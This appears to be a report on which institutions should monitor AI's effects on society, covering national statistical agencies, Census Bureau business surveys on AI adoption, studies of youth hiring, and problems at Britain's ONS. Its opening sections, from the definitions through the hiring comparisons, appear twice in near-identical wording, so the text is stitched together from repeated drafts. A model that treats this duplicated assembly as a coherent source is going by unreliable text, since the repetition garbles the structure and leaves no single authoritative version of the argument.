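# Who Should Monitor AI's Effects on Society: Candidate Institutions and Their Independence

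## What a monitor of AI's social effects has to do

Societal AI monitoring is the repeated, published measurement of how artificial intelligence is spreading and what it does to work, security, information, health and institutions. One example is the share of firms that report using AI when asked the same question every quarter. Another would be a yearly count of frauds that involve a cloned voice. Several kinds of organization already do parts of this work: national statistical agencies, the government institutes that test advanced AI models, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), international panels of scientists, universities, nonprofits, and the companies that build the models. None has a settled mandate to do it for society as a whole, and people who support such monitoring disagree about who should do it.

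An indicator is a quantity measured the same way at intervals. The custodian is the institution responsible for collecting, checking, publishing and preserving the indicators.

A test shows what an AI product does at the time of testing, but a monitor of social effects has to find out what happens to people once the product is in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project examined commercial computer vision systems from several companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) classes both as periodic audits and reserves "monitoring" for measurement that continues over time, so that it detects changes as they happen.

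Monitoring also differs from regulation. A regulator sets rules and punishes those who break them, while a monitor can report that a harm has doubled but cannot order anyone to stop. Both can use the same measurements, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to use them to check compliance, though a company may answer a questionnaire less frankly when the sender can also fine it. Forecasters predict future events from past and present data, including data that monitors collect.

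### The 2021 proposal

When the paper appeared, Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Clark at Anthropic, a developer (a company that trains and offers general-purpose AI models). An early argument for public monitoring therefore came partly from within the industry to be monitored. They complained that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They proposed that governments build their own monitoring capacity, set the objectives, keep the core datasets in public hands, and contract some of the work out to universities and firms. They advised starting with small pilots, each tied to a department that wanted the results, because they thought a measurement body could easily fail by producing output that no policymaker used.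 Their suggested pilots included tracking AI adoption by sector, keeping a national record of harms, and following the use of AI for economically relevant tasks.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful products that officials had no tools to examine, lawmakers would be taken by surprise and legislate in a hurry, and private money would fund monitoring schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

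In a footnote, the paper describes governments analysing whatever AI was commercially available, with no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer would get. That was reasonable when the leading examples were facial recognition products, which an official can buy and test, but it is now out of date. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and what matters socially is mostly what they do with it, which no customer can see.

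In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concluded that AI's economic and social effects will stay hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and developers give those systems more access. By then the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report), which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, had reached its second edition. Both assess evidence that others have gathered, and some proposals would give the gathering and the assessing to different institutions.

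### From a question to a series

A monitor that wants to know whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring must first decide what to count, and its decisions can change the answer. It could measure the hiring rate, which is the number of new hires relative to the number employed, or the total number of young people in work. It must also decide whether "entry-level" means ages 22 to 25 or 15 to 29, and which occupations count as exposed to AI, meaning that AI could technically do or assist with their tasks.

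Next, the monitor needs data. It can collect new data through surveys, tests or company records (primary collection), or assess and summarise what others have gathered (synthesis). It then has to check the data. Some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and the United Nations panel warns that this "AI washing" distorts the headline figures. A monitor that only counted announcements would wrongly attribute those layoffs to AI.

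A monitor should publish its figures on dates fixed in advance. If it can choose when to publish, anyone with influence over it can have an embarrassing figure delayed until after an election or a share sale. If the date is fixed, outsiders will at least notice the delay.

Last, the custodian has to preserve the series. It keeps the old values and documentation, and it holds the question, sample and method steady. When one of these has to change, it runs the old and new versions side by side long enough to connect them. Otherwise it creates a series break, and later values can't be compared with earlier ones. This is unusually difficult with AI because the subject keeps changing. A question about "machine learning" written in 2019 would probably miss a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot in 2026, but rewording it to include the clerk breaks the series.

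### Three kinds of data, one question about hiring

The most familiar data are the labour surveys run by statistical agencies and the tax and benefit records held by governments, but private firms hold some of the most detailed files. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records on individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, and they remained even without technology firms in the data.

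A 2026 update puts the gap at 19 percent. Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), a French press account, reports that the gap came mainly from slower recruitment rather than layoffs, and that the researchers present it as a correlation, without claiming that AI alone is responsible. Newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*, a Greek account, reports that young people's employment fell by 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose by 10 percent in less exposed ones. These look like the components of the gap, since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81. Nearly half of the gap, then, comes from growth in the comparison group. The 19 percent figure therefore does not mean that one junior post in five has vanished, and it is compatible with AI steering young people into other work.

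Statistics Canada looked at a similar question using its labour force surveys and found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports hiring rates for the six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the six months before August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the rate fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in the jobs most open to substitution. One would expect the reverse if AI were the main cause of the decline.

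The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. But the Canadian data, which go back to 2006, show a rate above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have over-hired during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, also pointed to tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth as possible explanations.

The American and Canadian results need not contradict each other, because one team counted people in work, the other counted hires, and they studied different age groups. Both sorted jobs by exposure to AI, which is a weakness because a job can be highly exposed at a firm that has never bought an AI product. The Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies depend on such proxies because data on actual adoption by occupation are scarce.

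I think the age of the workers counted also explains at least part of a contrast that the UN panel draws between countries. The panel compares the American decline among young workers with Danish research that found near-zero effects on employment, hours or wages, and takes the difference as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. Institutions may matter, but Bengio and colleagues cite a US national study that, like the Danish one, found no link with overall employment, and the declines they report are among early-career workers.

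## What a monitor of AI's social effects has to do

Societal AI monitoring is the repeated, published measurement of how AI is spreading and how it affects work, security, information, health and institutions. One example is the share of firms that use AI, measured every quarter with the same survey question. A yearly count of frauds that involve a cloned voice would be another. Several kinds of body already do parts of this work: national statistical agencies, the government institutes that test advanced AI models, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), international scientific panels, universities, nonprofits, and the companies that build the models. None has a settled mandate to do it for society as a whole, and supporters of such monitoring disagree about who should do it.

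An indicator is a quantity measured the same way at intervals. The custodian is the institution responsible for collecting, checking, publishing and preserving the indicators.

Testing a model shows what it does on the day of the test, while monitoring its social effects means tracking what happens to people once it is in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial computer vision systems from several companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, class both as periodic audits and reserve the word "monitoring" for ongoing measurement that detects changes as they happen.

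Monitoring also differs from regulation. A regulator sets rules and punishes those who break them, whereas a monitor may report that a harm has doubled but cannot order anyone to stop causing it. Both can use the same measurements. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to use them to check compliance as well, though a company may answer a questionnaire less frankly when the sender can also fine it. Forecasters predict future events from past and present data, which a monitor can supply.

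### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Clark at Anthropic, a developer (a company that trains and offers general-purpose AI models), so this early argument for public monitoring came partly from within the industry to be monitored. They complained that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI through slow and haphazard means such as convening experts. They proposed that governments build their own monitoring capacity, set the objectives, keep the core datasets in public hands, and contract some of the work out to universities and firms. They advised starting with small pilots, each tied to a clear policy need, because they thought the likely way to fail was to set up a measurement body whose output no policymaker used. Their suggested pilots included tracking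 AI adoption by sector, keeping a national record of harms, and following the use of AI for economically relevant tasks.

They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful products that officials had no tools to deal with. Lawmakers, surprised by events, would legislate in a hurry, and private funders would pay for monitoring schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

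One footnote in the paper is out of date. It describes governments analysing commercially available systems with no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer has. That was reasonable when the leading examples were facial recognition products, which an official can buy and test. But more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and its social effects depend mostly on how they use it, which no customer can see.

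In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concluded that AI's economic and social effects will stay hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and developers give those systems additional access. By then the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and which Yoshua Bengio chairs, had reached its second edition. Both groups of scientists assess evidence that others have gathered, and some proposals would assign the gathering and the assessing to different institutions.

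### From a question to a series

A monitor that wants to know whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring must first choose what to measure, and its choices can change the answer. It could measure the hiring rate, which is the number of new hires relative to the number employed, or the total number of young people in work. It must also decide whether "entry-level" means ages 22 to 25 or 15 to 29, and which occupations count as exposed to AI, meaning that AI could technically do or assist with their tasks.

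Next, the monitor needs data. It can gather new data from surveys, tests or company records (primary collection), or assess and summarise what others have gathered (synthesis). It must then check the data. The United Nations panel warns of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and finds the problem especially acute in layoffs that employers publicly attribute to AI. A monitor that only counted these announcements would include some layoffs that AI did not cause.

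A monitor should publish its figures on dates set in advance. If it can choose when to publish, anyone with influence over it can press it to hold back an awkward figure until after an election or a share sale. With a fixed date, outsiders will at least notice the delay.

Last, the custodian has to preserve the series. It keeps the old values and documentation, and it holds the question, the sample and the method steady. When one of these has to change, it runs the old and new versions side by side long enough to connect them. Otherwise it creates a series break, and later values cannot be compared with earlier ones. AI makes this unusually difficult because the subject keeps changing. A question about "machine learning" written in 2019 would probably miss a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot in 2026, and rewording it to include the clerk breaks the series.

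### Three kinds of data, one question about hiring

The most familiar data are surveys and administrative records. Statistical agencies run the large labour surveys, and governments hold tax and benefit records, but private firms hold some very detailed files. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records on individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that, after controlling for firm-wide shocks, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines clustered in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, and they remained with technology firms excluded.

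A 2026 update puts the gap at 19 percent. According to a French press account, Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the gap came mainly from slower hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers present it as a correlation, without claiming that AI alone is responsible. A Greek account, Newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*, gives what appear to be the components of the gap: young people's employment fell by 11 percent in the most exposed 40 percent of occupations and rose by 10 percent in less exposed ones. Together these changes produce a gap of about 19 percent, since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, which is compatible with AI steering young people into other work. The 19 percent figure does not mean that one in five junior jobs has disappeared.

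Statistics Canada studied a similar question using its labour force surveys and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* compares hiring in the six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with hiring in the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4 percent to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 percent to 3 percent in jobs where AI could more easily replace workers. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the larger fall in the second group.

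The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. But the Canadian series goes back to 2006, and the rate had climbed above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have over-hired during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, also pointed to tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth as competing explanations.

The American and Canadian results do not necessarily contradict each other, since one team counted people in work and the other counted hires, in different countries and age groups. But both studies share a weakness, because they sorted jobs by exposure to AI, and a job can be highly exposed at a firm that has never bought an AI product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that most studies rely on such proxies because data on actual adoption by occupation are scarce.

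The choice of whom to count may also explain a contrast that the United Nations panel draws between countries. The panel compares the American decline among young workers with Danish research that found near-zero effects on employment, hours or wages, and takes the difference as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. Institutions may shape it, but the difference may reflect workers' ages as much as their countries. Bengio and colleagues cite a national study from the United States that, like the Danish one, found no link between AI and overall employment, while the declines they report are among early-career workers.

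Developers' records could fill part of the gap in data on adoption. Their usage logs show what people ask a model to do, and the companies publish selected pieces. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a figure that nobody outside the company could have produced. Microsoft produced the comparison of national adoption rates that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, estimating the rates largely from Windows users.

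A monitor might learn from logs that a firm's staff began handing document review to a model in the spring, but not that the firm hired fewer graduates in the autumn. To find that out, it would have to link the logs to payroll or survey records, which is difficult and raises privacy questions. The United Nations panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting users, and that they may be unable to see any use of open models that people download and run themselves.

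Developers also hold incident records, which are accounts of harm or malfunction. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain independent databases of such records. A monitor of fraud or security needs these records, but they are almost useless for the question about hiring, because nobody files an incident report when an employer doesn't open a vacancy.

The remaining source of evidence is model tests. Academics and government institutes run some, but developers run many of the most important ones, and according to the United Nations panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems could match or outperform up to 47 percent of industry professionals on a set of economically valuable tasks. A monitor can use such a result to decide which occupations to watch, but not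 to find out whether employers have bought the system, whether it works in a real office, or whether cheaper output brings in enough new business that the firm hires more juniors. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat tests of work tasks as a rough guide to where effects may fall and an unreliable predictor of employment or wages.

Test results can exist before a product goes on sale, and usage data within days of its release, but a change in employment may take years to stand out from normal fluctuations in the labour market. Developers therefore hold most of the earliest evidence, and the public bodies that run labour surveys get theirs last.

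### The evidence dilemma

Both international groups describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". The United Nations panel emphasizes that governments need evidence to make consequential decisions but may get it too late to make them. Bengio and colleagues write that acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

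For example, a government that subsidised entry-level jobs today might be paying firms to offset a fall in hiring caused by the end of the pandemic boom, not by AI. But if it waited for five more years of payroll data, it might find that a cohort of workers had missed out on first jobs.

Better monitoring shortens the wait but cannot remove the dilemma, because data about this year's systems cannot settle what later ones will do. Officials may also treat the next data release as a reason to put off a decision. Still, the dilemma is a strong reason to start measuring before anyone agrees on policy. Economists can study hiring in 2022 because payroll firms and statistical agencies kept records for other purposes, but they can no longer collect the reasons managers would have given then for leaving a post unfilled.

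### Four tests for a custodian

Whittlestone and Clark observed that the hosts of existing AI indexes lacked government-level access to data and that some might not last long. They also warned about commercially funded monitoring, which raises concerns about money and influence. Any candidate can therefore be judged on four criteria: data access, funding, freedom from capture, and continuity.

A monitor needs access to the right figures, and it matters whether the holder of those figures can later withdraw them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank ADP for access to its records, and a series built on that arrangement would last only as long as ADP was willing to share them. For funding, it matters who pays and whether the payer also chooses the questions.

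A monitor is captured when its questions, methods or findings come to serve those it monitors, or those who fund or appoint it. This can happen even when every figure it publishes is correct. Suppose a developer pays for a university's annual report on AI and work, and supplies usage logs for it. The logs contain plenty of data on hours saved but none on recruitment, so the report covers hours saved each year, and the researchers hesitate to propose a chapter that might lead the developer to withdraw the logs. A government can also capture a monitor. Suppose a minister has promised that AI will create jobs for young people, and the statistical office, whose head the minister appoints, widens its definition of "entry-level" shortly before the figures are due. The broader category hides the decline in the jobs originally counted as entry-level, and the office discontinues the old series.

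These tests conflict. A body close to developers may get the best data but also be the easiest for them to influence, while a more independent one may have little to publish.

Continuity is whether the work survives a change of budget, leadership or fashion. From 2015 to 2017 Amazon held a yearly competition in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves, and each round showed how well robots could do a commercially important job. Amazon then ended the competition. Whittlestone and Clark understood that it did so because progress had been slower than the company hoped. A public monitor would have wanted to keep recording progress even when it was slow.

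## The case for national statistical agencies

The US Census Bureau ran its survey of manufacturers from 1949 to 2021 and then merged it into a broader one (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*). Amazon's robot competition, by comparison, lasted three years. The Bureau's record of sustaining a survey is the simplest argument for making a statistical agency responsible for monitoring AI's effects. Measuring a whole society at intervals is already such an agency's job, and it has tools that a university or an AI safety institute would need years to build.

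### What a statistical agency brings

A trustworthy survey needs a good list to sample from. Governments compile business registers, largely from tax records, that cover nearly every employer in a country and record its industry, location and size. The U.S. Census Bureau randomly selects about 1.2 million of roughly 5.8 million employer businesses for the survey that now includes its AI questions, according to its *Supporting Statement Section B*. Because each business has a known chance of selection, statisticians can scale the answers up to the whole economy and state a margin of error. A consultancy that polls its own clients can't do this, since nobody knows how those clients differ from other firms.

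Random selection only helps if the selected firms respond. Firms that don't respond may use AI more or less than those that do, and the returned forms won't show which. Statistical agencies have sometimes achieved high response rates. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) reports that the Census Bureau sent the first wave of its Annual Business Survey to over 850,000 firms in 2018, and 69 percent responded.

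The U.S. Census Bureau tells firms in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* that federal law requires it to keep each firm's responses confidential and to use them only for official statistics. This encourages frank answers, because a manager can report that software has replaced two bookkeepers without a regulator or competitor finding out. The Bureau also publishes its AI figures at 10 am every other Thursday (Simon Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026), and this fixed schedule makes delays visible.

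Official statisticians also have a written set of principles. The UN's regional commission for Europe adopted it in 1992, according to the anniversary page *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, and the General Assembly endorsed it in 2014. Under the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), agencies choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, explain them publicly, and may comment when someone misuses the figures. For example, an agency may object if a minister claims a surge in AI use that came from a change in the survey question.

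The UN's ten principles of official statistics don't mention release dates, which countries fix under their own rules, and the General Assembly resolution endorsing the principles sets no penalty for violating them. The Assembly stressed that national laws and institutions have to guarantee the principles. In the United States, those laws and institutions did not protect the commissioner of labor statistics, whom the president dismissed in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

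### Asking American businesses about AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is the main official source on AI use by American firms. The Bureau divides its sample of 1.2 million businesses into six panels and contacts a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire about once every twelve weeks for a year. Participation is voluntary, and businesses can answer most questions by ticking a box. The Bureau publishes results within two weeks of collection but classes them as experimental.

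The Bureau began asking the AI questions in September 2023. Its economists wanted them because the annual survey's results are often two years out of date, and the economists had only just finished analysing that survey's questions on automation when the first wave of large language models appeared.

The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025 it changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions". Both versions gave the same examples of AI, including machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. A law firm that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

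After the Census Bureau reworded its question about AI use, the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the increase to the new wording, which included marketing, administration, finance and other functions that the old question had left out. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with results from an extra set of questions that the Bureau asked from November 2025 to February 2026. Among firms that used AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing and 45 percent in strategy and business development. Production, which the old question had asked about for two years, was among the least common uses.

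A second change followed within a year. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). From 19 October the Bureau asked whether a business had used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the examples, which now include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, has the fullest run of results since November 2025, compiled from the Bureau's releases.

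| Wording | First result | Latest result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (late 2025) | Dinlersoz and colleagues; St. Louis Fed |
| AI in any business function | 17.3% (two weeks to 16 November 2025) | 24.6% (two weeks to 4 October 2026) | Kent Applied |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% (two weeks to 18 October 2026) | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) | Kent Applied |

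Only differences within a row can safely be read as changes in AI use. On that basis, the share of American employers using AI rose by more than seven percentage points in under eleven months. Single results are noisy, partly because a different panel answers each time. For example, the figure fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two surveys early in 2026 and then recovered. Willison recalls a chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management that seemed to show AI use falling among the largest companies in the summer of 2025. By October 2026, about 40 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI. The broader question accounts for part of the increase, but these firms' share also rose by roughly ten points between February and October under the same wording.

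The adoption of "Super Intelligence" coincided with an odd change in the answers. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of businesses that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent in a single step, while "yes" slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and "no" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 percent. Nobody has established the cause. Whether use appears to be rising or falling now depends on how the "do not know" answers are counted. The Bureau's published rate includes them in the total, which gives a small decline. Published studies of the Annual Business Survey leave them out, and by that method the share of users rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent.

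The episode also weakens the claim that agencies choose their methods on professional grounds. The Bureau cited the executive order as its reason for the new wording, rather than evidence about how businesses understood the old wording. It kept a bridging phrase in the question, which probably limited the damage. But it changed the name and the examples together, so analysts will find it hard to separate their effects.

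The survey also asks whether a business expects to use AI in the next six months, which provides a forecast that can be checked later. Few other AI indicators offer this. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9 percent of firms expected to use AI when asked at the start of 2025, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with that. The forecast made around April 2026 was about 22 percent by the autumn, and actual use was a little higher.

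### Europe, Canada and Britain

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, compiles an annual survey of technology use by enterprises with ten or more employees. European law requires member states to supply the data. The survey asks about specific AI technologies rather than AI in general, such as software that analyses text, recognises speech or generates language, and a firm counts as a user if it has at least one. By this measure, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. The 2025 figures ranged from about 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark.

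Naming the technologies helps managers who don't think of an invoice scanner as AI to answer accurately. But Eurostat has to revise the list as products change, and each revision risks a break in the series. An annual survey also tracks fast growth poorly, because a change as large as six and a half points shows up all at once.

Statistics Canada asks firms in its quarterly business survey whether they have used AI to produce goods or deliver services. The wording is close to that of the original American question, but it covers the previous twelve months. The share of firms reporting use doubled from 6.1 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 12.2 percent a year later. The American figure was nearly 9.5 percent in May 2025. These figures do not show that Canada was ahead, because only the Canadian survey would still count in the spring a firm that had tried a chatbot once the previous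 autumn.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about AI in a voluntary fortnightly survey, in which the share of businesses using some form of AI rose from about 9 percent in September 2023 to 23 percent two years later. All of these agencies found rapid growth using different questions and samples, which is fairly good evidence that the growth was real. The levels are not directly comparable, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, which make up most of any business register. Even its 20 percent and the American 17 percent of late 2025 describe different populations.

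### What business surveys miss

A yes-or-no survey question about AI use gives a bakery that asked a chatbot for one recipe the same weight as a bank that runs its fraud checks on AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Weighting by employment helps a little. According to the working-paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the 18 percent of American firms that used AI in some business function employed 32 percent of workers. But that figure doesn't show how many of those workers used AI, or for how long.

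The figure reported as "the AI adoption rate" can vary widely depending on the unit measured. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025, in which 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

Surveys of firms miss some of the AI use by their workers. When the firm survey still put adoption at 5 to 7 percent, surveys of workers suggested that 35 to 40 percent used AI on the job. The San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes this gap mostly to survey design, and the firm survey's broader wording has since closed part of it. But employees sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. In the Census Bureau's extra questions, 23 percent of firms said their workers used AI for work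 tasks, while 18 percent said they used it in a business function. Even the higher figure includes only use that managers know about and are willing to report. A clerk who pastes contracts into a personal chatbot account against company policy would probably appear only in a survey of workers.

Managers can also overlook AI inside equipment they bought for another reason. In a 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, the Bureau first prompted respondents with specific functions and applications, such as quality control and machine vision. On that basis, 23 percent of plants used some form of AI, compared with 13 percent under a narrower definition close to the one in the annual survey.

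Business surveys are of little use for measuring harms to individuals, because employers cannot report how many people lost savings to a voice-cloning scam or came to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Statistical agencies also run household surveys, and could add questions about AI to them. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, for example, already counts frauds that victims never report to the police. But victims who cannot tell whether a voice was synthetic would give unreliable answers. BTOS also excludes many of the self-employed people whose work generative AI can most easily replace, such as freelance translators and illustrators, because it covers only businesses with employees.

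The use of AI inside the companies that develop it may matter more than use anywhere else, because it affects how quickly the next models arrive. In BTOS, a developer that writes most of its software with its own model counts as one "yes", the same as a bakery that uses AI. An agency also cannot publish what a single company told it, because companies answer frankly only when their answers are confidential. Statistics on three or four firms may reveal almost as much, and the Bureau has withheld an AI figure for the whole utilities sector for this reason.

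The Bureau's economists also worked with Carnegie Mellon University to explore whether companies that make AI could supply information about their business customers, which would have measured adoption without surveying those customers. The Bureau judged the idea infeasible at the time because of problems with measurement, processing and confidentiality, according to Dinlersoz and colleagues, so developers' usage records remain outside the official system.

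National agencies have difficulty tracking effects that cross borders. If a retailer in Ohio replaces a contractor's call centre in Manila with a voice agent, the American survey records another AI user and the Philippine labour survey records fewer jobs, but neither agency has a record that connects the two.

### Slow questions and missing answers

Critics say statistical agencies move too slowly for AI, and the timeline for the Bureau's extra questions partly supports them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* records that the White House budget office approved the plan in May 2025, on condition that the Bureau first finish cognitive testing, in which interviewers ask trial respondents how they understand each question. The questions went out in November. The results appeared the following spring, about a year after the approval, and developers can release several new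 models in that time.

The complaint is out of date for the core question, however. The Bureau first asked it ten months after ChatGPT appeared and has reported results every two weeks since, except for an interruption during the 2025 government shutdown. The survey, BTOS, grew out of one that tracked small businesses through the pandemic. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin 2026), a set of slides by an economist at the Bureau, compares the present with the 1990s, when the statistical system was not ready to measure the effects of computers and online commerce. Since then the Bureau has built databases that follow firms and workers over time. Jarmin accepts that it is still difficult to show from BTOS what AI adoption causes.

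Falling response rates are a more serious objection. In its 2024 filing, the Bureau expected at least 30 percent of businesses to answer BTOS. *The Emerging AI ’Révolution Tranquille’ in America* (2025) gives an average of 16 percent for the AI questions in the survey's earlier years, and Bonney and colleagues report around 10 percent for the period of the extra questions. The rates may have been calculated differently, so the decline is uncertain, but all three are far below the 2018 rate of 69 percent.

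About 117,000 businesses answered during those months, which makes the random error small, but a large sample does not reduce bias. If 15 percent of firms used AI, and 12 percent of them answered the survey compared with 9.6 percent of other firms, the survey would put AI use at 18 percent. Statisticians can correct for industry, place and size because the register records them, but it does not record whether a manager likes new technology and online forms. If the bias stays about the same from year to year, the trend is more reliable than the level.

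Linked administrative data can fill some of the gap without requiring anyone to complete another form. Researchers joined answers to the Annual Business Survey with the Census Bureau's long-running database of firms to test whether large firms adopt AI or firms that adopt AI become large. They found that size came first, which a survey taken at one point in time could not have established.

Bureau researchers have also searched the text of 60 million applications for an employer tax number, filed between 2004 and 2023, for businesses planning to make or use AI. They found about 22,000, and the rate of such applications turned upward in 2012, 2016 and 2023. The method gives them a long series and places little burden on businesses. It doesn't cover older firms that take up AI later, and an entrepreneur may mention AI mainly to sound sophisticated. Applications also don't reliably distinguish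 firms that make AI from firms that use it.

Agencies can bring in outside experts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu and other academic economists helped write the Bureau's questions. Much of the skill in writing them lies in knowing how a busy manager will read a sentence, which statisticians are better placed to judge than engineers. Choosing which technology to ask about is harder. The Bureau added a question on self-checkout lanes to its 2017 economic census, expecting them to become universal, but some supermarkets then removed theirs and Amazon opened shops with no checkout at all.

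Funding is a constant worry for statistical agencies. The Bureau's own economists say that its plans to keep asking about AI depend on funding. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it no longer had the resources. Even the largest surveys can be delayed. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the Census Bureau published the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its main yearly survey of households, six weeks late, and that in November 2026 its calendar listed the date of the next batch only as "TBD". Because they knew when the data normally appeared, more than 100 organizations had already been able to write to the commerce secretary to complain, but the Bureau still had not set a date.

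### The trouble at the ONS

Britain's experience shows the risk of relying on even a respected agency. In October 2023 the ONS suspended the employment and unemployment estimates from its Labour Force Survey, after the response rate had fallen to about 17 percent. It published estimates based on payroll tax records and benefit claims instead. These could indicate roughly how total employment was moving, but they were a poor substitute for a survey that asks people about their occupation, hours and search for work, which are details that a study of AI and entry-level jobs needs. The ONS resumed the survey estimates in February 2024 with a warning about their quality.

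In March 2025 the ONS also paused its producer price indices after finding an error in them. It later acknowledged that it had overstated consumer price inflation for April because a government department had supplied wrong vehicle tax figures.

The government and the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, asked Robert Devereux, a former head of the Department for Work and Pensions, to review the office's performance and culture. In his June 2025 report, he traced most of the office's well-known problems to its own performance, though people in many countries have also become less willing to answer surveys. He criticised its planning and budgeting and found senior managers reluctant to hear bad news. He also recommended separating the job of chief statistician from that of running the office.

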